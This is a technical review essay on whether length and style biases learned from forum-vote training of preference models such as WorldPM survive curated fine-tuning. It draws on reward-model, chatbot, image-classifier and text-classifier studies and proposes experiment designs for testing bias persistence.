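For the smaller model, the forum stage narrowed the gap in all nine comparisons, by an average of 10 points with HelpSteer2 and between 5 and 6 points with the other two sets. Some effect of the forum stage therefore remained after fine-tuning on RLHFlow, the largest curated set by the developers' count.

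The forum-trained model's results on RM-Bench's chat questions suggest that, after fine-tuning, it had less length bias than the model trained without forum votes. This may be surprising, since Stack Exchange voters slightly favour longer answers. On these questions, the incorrect response is usually the longer one. Liu and colleagues report that the fully formatted responses average 423 tokens when correct and 489 when they contain an error. A model that overvalues length will therefore tend to pick the wrong response, and the forum-trained model did so less often.

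A likely explanation is that WorldPM spent most of its forum stage learning the exceptions where shorter answers win, while the baseline had to learn them from the curated pairs alone. The forum learning that survived fine-tuning may therefore be WorldPM's knowledge of these exceptions.

For the larger model, the effect is harder to detect. The forum stage narrowed the gap by an average of 2.9 points with HelpSteer2 and 1.5 with UltraFeedback, and it made almost no difference with RLHFlow. The clearest reduction was on Chat-Hard with HelpSteer2, from 15.5 to 7.0 points, but with the same curated set, the gap on RM-Bench's chat questions widened from 3.5 to 6.2. Larger baselines already had smaller gaps on most of these tests, so the forum stage had less to improve.

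### Other explanations for the smaller gap

A smaller gap could also mean that the forum-trained model is better at finding errors. The correct response in RM-Bench's chat questions tends to be shorter, so a correction that rewards shortness helps any model that scores the responses about equally, even if length doesn't affect its scores. A model that already detects the error gains less from the correction.

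The results with RLHFlow count against this explanation. Without style control, the forum stage raised the smaller model's score from 73.5 to 86 correct choices out of 129, counting a tie as half. With style control, the score rose only from 106 to 106.5. If the forum-trained model were much better at finding errors, it should have kept more of its lead under style control.

However, length and formatting alone may identify most of the correct responses in this test, in which case the correction would raise almost any model to a similar score. All 12 models do have corrected scores between 78% and 86%. Wang and colleagues do not report how accurately style alone predicts the correct response, or publish the fitted weights that would confirm whether the models overvalued length.

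The researchers also fitted the correction's five weights on the same questions they used to measure accuracy. With only 129 questions, some of the improvement could come from fitting chance patterns. This would inflate the corrected scores of both models in a pair, so it probably affects the size of each gap more than the difference between the two gaps.

*RM-Bench* gives 183 chat questions in its text but 129 in its statistics, and the WorldPM scores are consistent with 129 questions. A single accuracy score on that many questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 2.7-point widening of the difference for the larger model could easily be chance. The reductions of about 9 points for the smaller model are more convincing, especially since OffsetBias and Chat-Hard show the same pattern.

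But these results are not fully independent, because the three smaller models with a forum stage all started from the same WorldPM model. Wang and colleagues also appear to have trained each model only once. A second forum run with the same data in a different order might have produced a model that used style differently. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the votes rather than from that particular run.

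RM-Bench contains better material for this comparison. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. In the "hard" comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, and in the "easy" ones the correct response does. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a model depends on style. Wang and colleagues used only the original responses and relied on their statistical correction.

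*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports scores for two models with no separate forum stage. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on the easy comparisons and 42.1% on the hard ones. A newer 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 97.0% and 86.5%. More and better curated data can evidently reduce style errors a great deal, so a forum stage is not the only way to reduce them. However, the Skywork data come from more than 40 public sources and may include some forum votes.

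### Effects on the chosen responses

A preference model can predict labels more accurately without improving the chatbot that relies on it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the fine-tuned models with best-of-N sampling. Each model chose from 64 responses per prompt, generated by a Qwen2.5 chatbot the same size as the model, and AI judges rated its choices. The table gives the results without and then with the forum stage.

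| Preference model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HelpSteer2 | 65.9 → 70.3 | 43.7 → 46.3 | 40.0 → 42.1 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 67.9 → 72.1 | 46.2 → 46.4 | 44.5 → 46.1 |
| 7B, RLHFlow | 72.4 → 74.6 | 53.2 → 51.0 | 46.2 → 46.3 |
| 72B, HelpSteer2 | 88.5 → 89.7 | 60.3 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 55.5 |
| 72B, UltraFeedback | 89.2 → 90.4 | 60.0 → 63.7 | 56.8 → 59.8 |
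| 72B, RLHFlow | 90.4 → 90.8 | 65.5 → 66.3 | 57.0 → 55.6 |

On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, the forum stage raised scores with every curated set. The 7-billion-parameter models gained more, perhaps because the larger models already scored near the top of the scale.

In the AlpacaEval results with RLHFlow, the forum stage lowered the smaller model's ordinary score by 2.3 points but barely changed its length-controlled score. This would be expected if the forum-trained model chose shorter responses of about the same quality. For the larger model, the forum stage raised the ordinary score by 0.8 points but lowered the length-controlled score by 1.4, which would fit a preference for longer responses.

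The larger model showed a similar but weaker pattern with the other two curated sets. With all three sets, the forum stage widened the difference between its ordinary and length-controlled AlpacaEval scores by 0.8 to 2.1 points. The 72-billion-parameter model may have kept a preference for longer responses from its forum training, even though WorldPM chose shorter responses as that training went on.

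Arena Hard's style correction suggests the opposite. For the larger model, it favoured the forum-trained version over its baseline with every curated set, which would be expected if that version chose shorter or plainer responses. The differences on both benchmarks may be due to chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The average length of the chosen responses would have been a simpler measure, but the researchers report it only for WorldPM before fine-tuning.

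### Reinforcement learning with a forum-trained model

Wang and colleagues also compared two preference models in Qwen's internal training process. Both had 72 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same in-house data, but only one started from WorldPM. The researchers used each model to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

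| Benchmark | Without forum stage | With forum stage |
|---|---|---|
| In-house mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| In-house programming | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| In-house open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| In-house creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| In-house instruction-following | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

Every score rose. The score on MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, also rose, from 8.56 to 8.62. The paper's summary reports gains of 4% to 8% on in-house tests, but only programming, creative writing and instruction-following improved that much. Mathematics gained 2.3 points and open questions gained 1.1.

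These results show that a forum stage can still affect a chatbot after curated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement was probably welcome, particularly in programming. The gain in creative writing is harder to interpret, because the forum-trained model may have rewarded either better writing or a style that happened to suit the benchmark's judge.

The in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method, and the researchers do not report these results with style control. They also do not describe how the two chatbots' writing differed. Comparing the chatbots' response lengths, formatting and use of anecdotes would have shown more directly whether any of the forum's tastes affected the responses users see.

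### Qwen's scores before and after fine-tuning

In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) scored one preference model after PMP and again after fine-tuning, whereas the studies discussed so far compared fine-tuned models with baselines. They fine-tuned it for one pass over comparisons that annotators had labelled under a standard guideline. The table gives the model's accuracy after each stage on seven sets of comparisons.

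| Test set | After PMP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, responses from before reinforcement learning | 62.68 | 74.78 |
| Qwen, responses that include later models | 61.62 | 69.71 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base | 76.52 | 73.98 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online | 65.43 | 64.57 |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.60 | 69.99 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 60.05 | 60.10 |
| OpenAI mathematical reasoning | 70.59 | 70.52 |

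Fine-tuning improved accuracy on Qwen's comparisons by 12.1 and 8.1 points. On the other sets, it changed accuracy by no more than 2.5 points. The model learned to predict the choices of Qwen's annotators without losing much of its ability to predict other people's.

The Stanford set is the most relevant because its labels come from Reddit votes. The model's accuracy on it was almost exactly the same before and after fine-tuning, so the curated comparisons did not make the model worse overall at predicting Reddit users' preferences. This is indirect evidence that fine-tuning preserved what the model had learned about those preferences.

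But an accuracy of 60% shows at most a weak ability to predict what Reddit voters like, and some of that could come from what the model learned about quality in general. The sources of the PMP data are unknown, so the first stage may have contained no Reddit votes. Bai and colleagues also give no score for a model that skipped PMP. If such a model reached 60% after the same fine-tuning, the first stage would have contributed nothing to the result.

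An unchanged average can also hide large changes in individual preferences. Suppose fine-tuning taught the model to reject jokes that Reddit voters liked, but also to recognise useful answers it had previously missed. If each change affected 5% of the pairs, overall accuracy would stay the same even though the model no longer favoured jokes. Comparing the model's choices pair by pair would reveal this, but the report gives only the averages.

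### Tests by other researchers

Other teams can test the fine-tuned WorldPM models that Qwen released. According to the page for one of them, *WorldPM-72B-HelpSteer2*, starting from WorldPM works better than training from scratch, but the page does not list the baselines behind that claim. To repeat the comparison, another team would first have to train its own baselines.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* tested the version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. The paper shares three authors from Fudan University with the WorldPM paper, so it is not entirely independent. Its main purpose was to test POLAR, an alternative form of pretraining that teaches a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. This pretraining needs no votes or other preference labels.

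The researchers used WorldPM and four other conventional reward models to train four chatbots by reinforcement learning, then averaged each chatbot's results on 20 benchmarks. Every chatbot had its highest average when trained with WorldPM. WorldPM's lead over the next best reward model ranged from 0.2 points for a Llama chatbot to 2.2 for an InternLM chatbot.

This confirms that WorldPM is useful outside Qwen, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the forum stage, because WorldPM has 72 billion parameters, the largest of the other four models has 27 billion, and the models were fine-tuned on different data. WorldPM's advantage also varied by task. The Llama chatbot trained with WorldPM scored 21.4 on general tasks, while those trained with the other four models scored between 24.6 and 26.5.

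The same paper includes a more informative comparison of reward models trained with and without POLAR's pretraining, all given the same fine-tuning. The models without it remained competitive at predicting preferences. But when they were used to train an InternLM chatbot, it averaged 59.5 with the smaller reward model and 60.8 with the larger, compared with 62.6 and 63.2 for the pretrained versions.

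POLAR's first stage contains no forum votes, so this is only an analogy. But it shows that an earlier training stage can affect the chatbot even when it barely changes a reward model's accuracy on preference tests. After fine-tuning on RLHFlow, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM and its baseline were almost equally accurate on average. They could still reward different behaviour when a chatbot produces responses unlike those in the tests.

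## Experiments that follow an inherited bias through fine-tuning

The WorldPM comparisons suggest that some effect of the forum stage survives fine-tuning, but accuracy scores don't show which preferences survived. Other researchers have picked a specific bias, such as favouring the word "freedom" or guessing that men are old, and followed it through fine-tuning. Some of these biases came from ordinary pretraining, and researchers planted or amplified the rest. None came from forum votes, so the results apply to forum biases only by analogy.

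### Agency and communion in ten reward models

The closest analogy comes from Christian and colleagues, who asked whether reward models inherit values from the language models they start from. They compared ten highly ranked reward models that anyone can download. Six start from Meta's Llama 3 language models and four from Google's Gemma 2.

In their method, exhaustive token search, the researchers give a reward model a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They score every token in its vocabulary as a response and rank the results. This is certain to find the model's highest-scoring one-token answers, which a test on sampled responses might miss. In earlier work with the method, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both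 on the same comparisons.

Christian and colleagues measured such differences with a dictionary in which psychologists have sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. In their main comparison of the ten models, the researchers scored only the dictionary's nouns to save computation.

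Across 27 wordings of the "greatest thing" question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Across 27 wordings that asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This suggests that the rankings depended on the question, because a model that scored "love" highly regardless of the question would also rank it highly as the worst thing.

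Some other differences failed this check. In a second dictionary, the Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, and the Llama-based models did the same with words about authority. Those differences may reflect each model's tendency to score certain words highly rather than what it treats as good.

The group averages for agency and communion differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the rankings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranking from the group that favours a kind of word would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference, so the two groups overlap a great deal. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion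 words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

The released models also differ in more than their starting point. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves.

### The same difference in the language models

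They first measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each noun as an answer. Llama favoured agency words and Gemma favoured communion words, as in the reward models. The pattern appeared in both the chat versions and the pretrained-only versions, so the difference existed before any fine-tuning for chat.

The researchers then treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes high-reward responses more probable, so the ratio between a response's probabilities in two models implies a reward that would turn one model into the other. The raw ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. To avoid this, they weighted it by the token's average probability:

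$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability in Gemma and $q$ its probability in Llama. For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers then compared every pairing of a Gemma 2 model and a Llama 3 model with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size.

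A reward model has a new output layer that takes as input the features the language model used to compute these probabilities, not the probabilities themselves, so any bias has to pass through the features. A forum stage, by contrast, also trains the output layer.

### How much preference data it took

The researchers next trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 updates and repeated the token search on each saved version.

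In a run on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap narrowed over the first four saved versions, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing. The two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

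The gap between the two models' treatment of agency and communion levelled off while the models were still changing. After 4,000 of the 9,578 updates, about one in eight pairs of tokens were not yet in their final order in the Llama-based model's ranking. The later updates changed many scores but did not narrow the gap.

To see whether more data would help, Christian and colleagues trained more models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The choice of collection made little difference, but narrowing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

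Every run made two passes over its data, so models trained on larger sets also received more updates, from about 1,600 for the smallest set to 13,000 for the largest. The plateau in the Skywork run suggests that more updates without new comparisons would not have closed the gap, but a learning rate that shrank during the run could also have caused the plateau.

Results from a third language model, Qwen2.5 3B, suggest that the 100,000 figure may not apply to every model. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. In the Skywork run, Qwen's gap did not narrow and may have widened, and the Qwen-based model still differed from both of the others after about 100,000 comparisons. WorldPM and its baselines all start from Qwen2.5, so comparing them would not reveal any preference for communion that they share.

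A gap also remained in two reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues call this gap striking. The training included the extra text-generation loss described earlier, which may have preserved the language model's biases too. Testing that would require training a second pair on the same data without the extra loss.

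The experiments have other limits besides the low-rank adapters. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, although the larger language models differed even more. The one-word answers are a bigger problem, because a high score for "Freedom" is weak evidence of how a model would rank two long answers to a programming question. Earlier work found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but these are much shorter than most chatbot responses.

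### Value trade-offs and reasoning errors in chatbots

Chatbots also keep some of the differences between the models they start from. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (also known as *Inside You Are Many Wolves*), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B through preference training. They trained each model on UltraFeedback and, separately, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, using two training methods on each dataset, which gave eight combinations.

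They tested how the chatbots balance honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The chatbot learns the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses what the expert would say from eight descriptions. The researchers then fitted a model of polite speech to the choices. It gives each possible remark $u$ a value:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

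The first term is higher when the baker could infer the true rating from the remark. The second is higher when the remark implies a better rating, and the third when the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The fitted weights $\omega$ show how much each term counts in a chatbot's choices.

The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Compared with HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback raised the weight both chatbots gave to information, while HH-RLHF raised the weight they gave to kindness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did throughout training, and their overall profiles did not converge.

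The balance of honesty and kindness that the chatbots projected did converge with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. It ended up about the same for all four combinations of chatbot and dataset, possibly because the same reward model scored the responses in every PPO run.

The study by Murthy and colleagues is weaker evidence for the influence of pretraining than the reward-model study. They started from chat versions of Qwen and Llama, which their developers had already fine-tuned, so the lasting differences could come from that earlier fine-tuning. They also made only one pass over each dataset, and longer training might have brought the chatbots closer together.

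In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping datasets. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random seeds for every combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the models what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it should exceed 74%.

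Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the instruction data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so low-rank adapters cannot be the only explanation. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result can't be attributed to their pretraining data alone.

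One test measured how much a conclusion's believability affected whether a model accepted a valid argument. On a scale from −1 to 1, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither had much of this bias. After fine-tuning on their original instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that appears only later. If training on forum votes can also leave a latent bias, a model might pass a bias test right after the forum stage and still acquire a bias in fine-tuning that its matched baseline does not.

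### Image classifiers

With image classifiers, researchers can plant a bias and control whether the fine-tuning data contradict it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Classifiers trained on the altered collection learned to associate the square with dogs. The researchers then fine-tuned these classifiers on images without squares to recognise other things, and counted how often adding a square turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

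The square still caused errors after fine-tuning, and it caused more when the researchers retrained only the output layer than when they retrained the whole network. When the whole network was retrained, other network designs were less affected by the square than the ResNet-18 used in most of the experiments. The frequency of squares in the original data made no clear difference to how much of the bias survived. By analogy, a preference model's bias may survive fine-tuning even if it was rare among the forum votes.

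In the next experiment, the fine-tuning images did contain squares, spread at random across all classes. Full fine-tuning removed the bias, but retraining only the output layer did not fully remove it.

Salman and colleagues also tested more natural biases. They trained a classifier on photographs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats, then fine-tuned it on 970 photographs of cats and dogs without people. Even after full fine-tuning, the classifier was still highly sensitive to people in the picture. They also fine-tuned ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with no planted bias, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Adding a chain-link pattern to images then pushed the classifiers' answers towards one class. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not show this effect.

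Their experiment with faces is harder to explain. In the first stage of training, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on 10,000 faces in which gender did not predict age. The classifier remained more sensitive to gender than one whose first-stage data had been balanced, even when they retrained every layer and used equal numbers of men and women.

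Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one classifier to tell men from women and others to recognise features such as hats, then fine-tuned them all to recognise 11 other features of faces. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-trained classifier ended up with more gender bias than the others on only four of the 11 features.

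Even on those four, the inherited part could disappear with more data. For earrings, the gender-trained classifier and the comparison classifier became about equally biased after around 512 fine-tuning images. Eye bags, which are harder to detect and more strongly linked to gender in the data, required about 4,096. Both classifiers could still be biased at that point, because they could have learned the same bias from the fine-tuning images.

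Wang and Russakovsky then changed the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned MoCo, a widely used image model, on 1,024 images in which women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, the same proportion as in their test images. The model wrongly detected eye bags far more often in men than in women. The table shows the results of raising the proportion of women in the fine-tuning images while leaving the test images unchanged. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

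| Women among fine-tuning faces with eye bags | Accuracy | False-positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

A modest change in the data removed almost nine-tenths of the bias and slightly reduced accuracy. When the researchers reweighted the existing images instead of finding new ones, the gap still shrank from −0.45 to −0.17 at the 40% setting.

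But the original fine-tuning images also linked eye bags with men, so they would have taught a classifier some bias even if it had started with none. Weakening the link removes part of that new bias as well, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the inherited bias.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they reached a different conclusion from Salman and colleagues because the earlier team froze most of the network's layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues also retrained every layer and several of the biases persisted.

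### Text classifiers

The same disagreement exists over text. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues changed the biases of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia.

Changing the pretrained model had little effect on the finished classifier's bias. The researchers tried to debias the pretrained model by removing gender-related directions from its representations of words. At every strength they used, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon's biography when the surgeon was a man. Even a model with no pretraining had much the same pattern of bias across occupations after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.93.

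The fine-tuning data explained far more than the pretrained model's bias did. A 10% increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's success on women relative to men. Debiasing weakened the pretrained model's association between women and nursing, but a reduction of that size went with a change of only 0.5%.

These results suggest that a developer should fix the fine-tuning data, but simple fixes did not work well either. Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation by dropping biographies from the larger group. The resulting biases across occupations had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. For the toxicity classifier, they deleted all comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people. The pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93, and classified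 the single word "gay" as toxic. In a model without pretraining, the same deletion left a pattern almost uncorrelated with the original (0.09).

The correlations show which groups a classifier treats worse, but not by how much. If balancing the data had halved every bias, the correlation would still be 1. So the correlations alone don't establish the paper's claim that the biases are also relatively stable in size.

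Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the reverse case, in which the first stage removes a bias and the second may bring it back. Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they react to the group's name. The researchers trained RoBERTa with a penalty on this reaction:

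$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w, x)^2$$

Here $\phi(w, x)$ is the change in the model's prediction for a text $x$ when the group name $w$ is deleted. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on new hate-speech data without the penalty.

Part of the improvement survived fine-tuning in one experiment, where both stages used posts from the social network Gab. The researchers added up how far each group's false-positive rate was from the overall rate. After fine-tuning, the total was 17.7 for a model with an ordinary first stage and 10.0 for one whose first stage included the penalty. Applying the penalty during fine-tuning itself gave a lower total, 4.8, although that model had no first stage.

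The benefit was smaller and less certain when the two stages used different sources. When the first stage used posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and fine-tuning used Gab, the penalty lowered the total from 14.0 to 12.2, well within the variation between runs. In a harder test, a single first stage had to remove several biases at once. This helped with some combinations of datasets, but others left the finished classifier more biased than one with an ordinary first stage.

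Jin and colleagues also tried to protect the improvement with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage weights, but the classifiers ended up about as biased as with ordinary fine-tuning, or slightly more so. Keeping weights close to their old values does not guarantee that the model keeps a particular behaviour.

### Neutral data and counterexamples

Differences in the fine-tuning data explain much of the disagreement between the studies. In the two-feature model, fine-tuning can correct a bias only if the relevant feature varies in the data. The table shows whether it did in the experiments in which researchers trained the whole network.

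| Inherited bias | Fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares suggest a dog | No squares | Persisted, but weaker |
| People suggest a dog | No people | Persisted |
| Names of groups suggest toxicity | No mention of the groups | Persisted |
| Yellow squares suggest a dog | Squares in every class at random | Disappeared |
| Eye bags suggest a man | Link with gender weakened | Fell by about nine-tenths |
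| Men look old, women young | Gender unrelated to age | Persisted |
| Surgeons are men, nurses women | Equal numbers in each occupation | Changed little |

In the first three rows, the fine-tuning data were neutral and contained nothing that could counter the bias, which persisted every time. This also explains why deleting every mention of a group fails with a pretrained model. It removes the harmless comments from which the classifier could have learned that the group's name isn't toxic.

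In the other four rows, the data included counterexamples, such as women with eye bags or old women, but only two of the four biases clearly shrank. Counterexamples therefore seem necessary to reduce a bias, but not always sufficient.

The occupation result is the easier exception to explain. The bias was almost the same in a model without pretraining, so most of it probably came from the biographies. Dropping some of the men's biographies added no examples of female surgeons. It also left the wording of the remaining biographies unchanged, and Steed and colleagues note that this wording can carry the bias.

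The faces are a real exception, because the comparison with a balanced first stage shows that the classifier inherited the bias. One possible reason is that age and gender depend on some of the same visual features, whereas a yellow square is easy to separate from the rest of a picture. Another possible reason is that both stages had the same task. The classifier had already learned to use gender when judging age, and the balanced faces only weakly discouraged this, since relying on gender was right as often as it was wrong. Balanced data also shrink a bias only gradually in the two-feature model.

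The two teams also used different standards for whether a bias persisted. Salman and colleagues counted a bias as persisting if the classifier remained more sensitive to gender than its baseline, however small the difference. Wang and Russakovsky treated a gap as closed when two classifiers' results became roughly equal, so they might consider a small inherited bias negligible even if Salman and colleagues would count it as persisting.

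Jin and colleagues' results suggest that inherited behaviour can partly survive fine-tuning on data that encourage the opposite. Training on ordinary hate-speech data makes a classifier react to group names, but an earlier training stage that suppressed this reaction still had an effect after fine-tuning.

### What carries over to forum votes

Forum biases resemble the biased faces more than the yellow squares in that the forum stage and curated fine-tuning have the same task, and the model usually keeps its output layer between them. In most of the other experiments, the second stage had a new task or a new output layer. A preference for long answers may therefore be harder to remove than those results suggest, since the model has already used length for the same task.

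On the other hand, a forum stage is far shorter than ordinary pretraining. The difference between Llama and Gemma comes from training on trillions of words, while WorldPM's forum stage took 1,536 updates. A bias learned so quickly might also be quicker to lose, although no experiment has compared it with a bias learned in pretraining.

The amount of curated data also matters. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate a single difference between two models, and HelpSteer2 has about half as many comparisons as the smallest set they used. The 100,000 figure is not a threshold for forum biases, because few of those comparisons are likely to have set agency against communion. A set in which most pairs contradicted the bias might have needed fewer comparisons.

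Most curated sets are probably close to neutral on forum tastes that seldom come up in chatbot responses, such as a liking for jokes and anecdotes. In this they resemble the cat and dog photographs with no people in them. A bias towards jokes could then reappear when a chatbot starts telling them.

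## What would show that a bias has been removed

No known study has measured a bias learned from forum votes, such as higher scores for jokes, in a preference model before and after curated fine-tuning. Searches of research preprints posted since mid-2024 found none, although a company may have run such a test without publishing it.

Separate studies have each done part of a direct test. Wang and colleagues trained preference models with and without a forum stage, but they measured accuracy rather than a specific bias. Christian and colleagues tracked a specific bias through fine-tuning, but that bias came from ordinary pretraining. Salman and colleagues planted biases and varied the fine-tuning data, but they worked with image classifiers.

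A study combining these parts would not need as much data as WorldPM. Wang and colleagues compared forums using only 800,000 pairs from each, about a twentieth of WorldPM's data. A short stage of training on forum votes would even suit this test, because WorldPM relied on length most heavily early in training.

### Why benchmark accuracy cannot settle the question

Two preference models can each be right on 90% of a benchmark's pairs and still disagree on 20% of them, if they make different mistakes. Their scores don't limit how much they can disagree on kinds of text that the benchmark lacks. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and Christian and colleagues see their results as a systematic case of it. The ten reward models they compared all did well on RewardBench, but in earlier work on the same models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently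 they ranked single-word answers.

Adding the missing kinds of text to the benchmark would help but would not be enough. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who reduces one bias in a preference model and then uses the model to train a chatbot. The chatbot may simply improve, or another bias may grow, with or without an improvement. The correction may also remove something useful and make the chatbot worse.

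Lamparth and colleagues proved that benchmark scores can be identical in all these cases. Their example keeps the preference model, the correction and the test responses fixed, and changes only the chatbot that the developer starts from. Every score on the test responses stays the same, even if the benchmark uses each response's true quality, but the outcomes for the trained chatbots differ. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It covers style-controlled accuracy, the main measure in the WorldPM comparisons.

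The same researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed without another taking its place. Twelve showed that the resulting chatbot was better but did not track its other biases.

### Training the models to compare

Researchers should name the bias in advance and confirm that the model has it after training on forum votes. If they test for a preference for long answers in a model that learned to prefer short ones, a result near zero after fine-tuning is little evidence that fine-tuning removed the bias they named.

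Researchers then need a matched baseline that skips the forum stage. A third group of models, trained on forum votes that the suspect feature doesn't predict, would help explain any difference. If the feature is length, for example, longer answers would win exactly half the pairs in this group's forum data. Salman and colleagues used a similar control with classifiers of cats and dogs. They compared a classifier first trained on photographs in which people appeared only with dogs to one first trained on photographs without people. If the ordinary forum-trained models keep a length bias and the balanced ones don't, the bias comes from the voters' preference for length, not from the extra training.

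Every group also needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and any newly initialised weights. Salman and colleagues ran five trials of their planted-square experiments. The forum stage has to be repeated too, because fine-tuning a single forum-trained model five times doesn't measure how much forum training runs differ.

The curated data should vary in amount and in kind. Christian and colleagues used four sizes, each about twice the last. Each size could have a neutral set, in which the two responses match on the suspect feature, and a counterexample set, in which the feature varies but is equally common among winners and losers. With three groups of models and five seeds, this design requires 120 fine-tuning runs and 10 forum stages. Some runs should use the same number of updates at every size, because larger sets usually bring more updates as well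 as more information.

Saving each model at regular intervals, as Christian and colleagues did, would show whether the bias has levelled off or is still falling when training ends. A bias that has levelled off above the baseline is much stronger evidence of persistence than one that is still falling, which a few more updates might have removed.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

It is hard to measure a single bias using ordinary responses because their features tend to go together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the chatbot and the post. A preference for short responses would therefore look like a preference for flattery, or vice versa.

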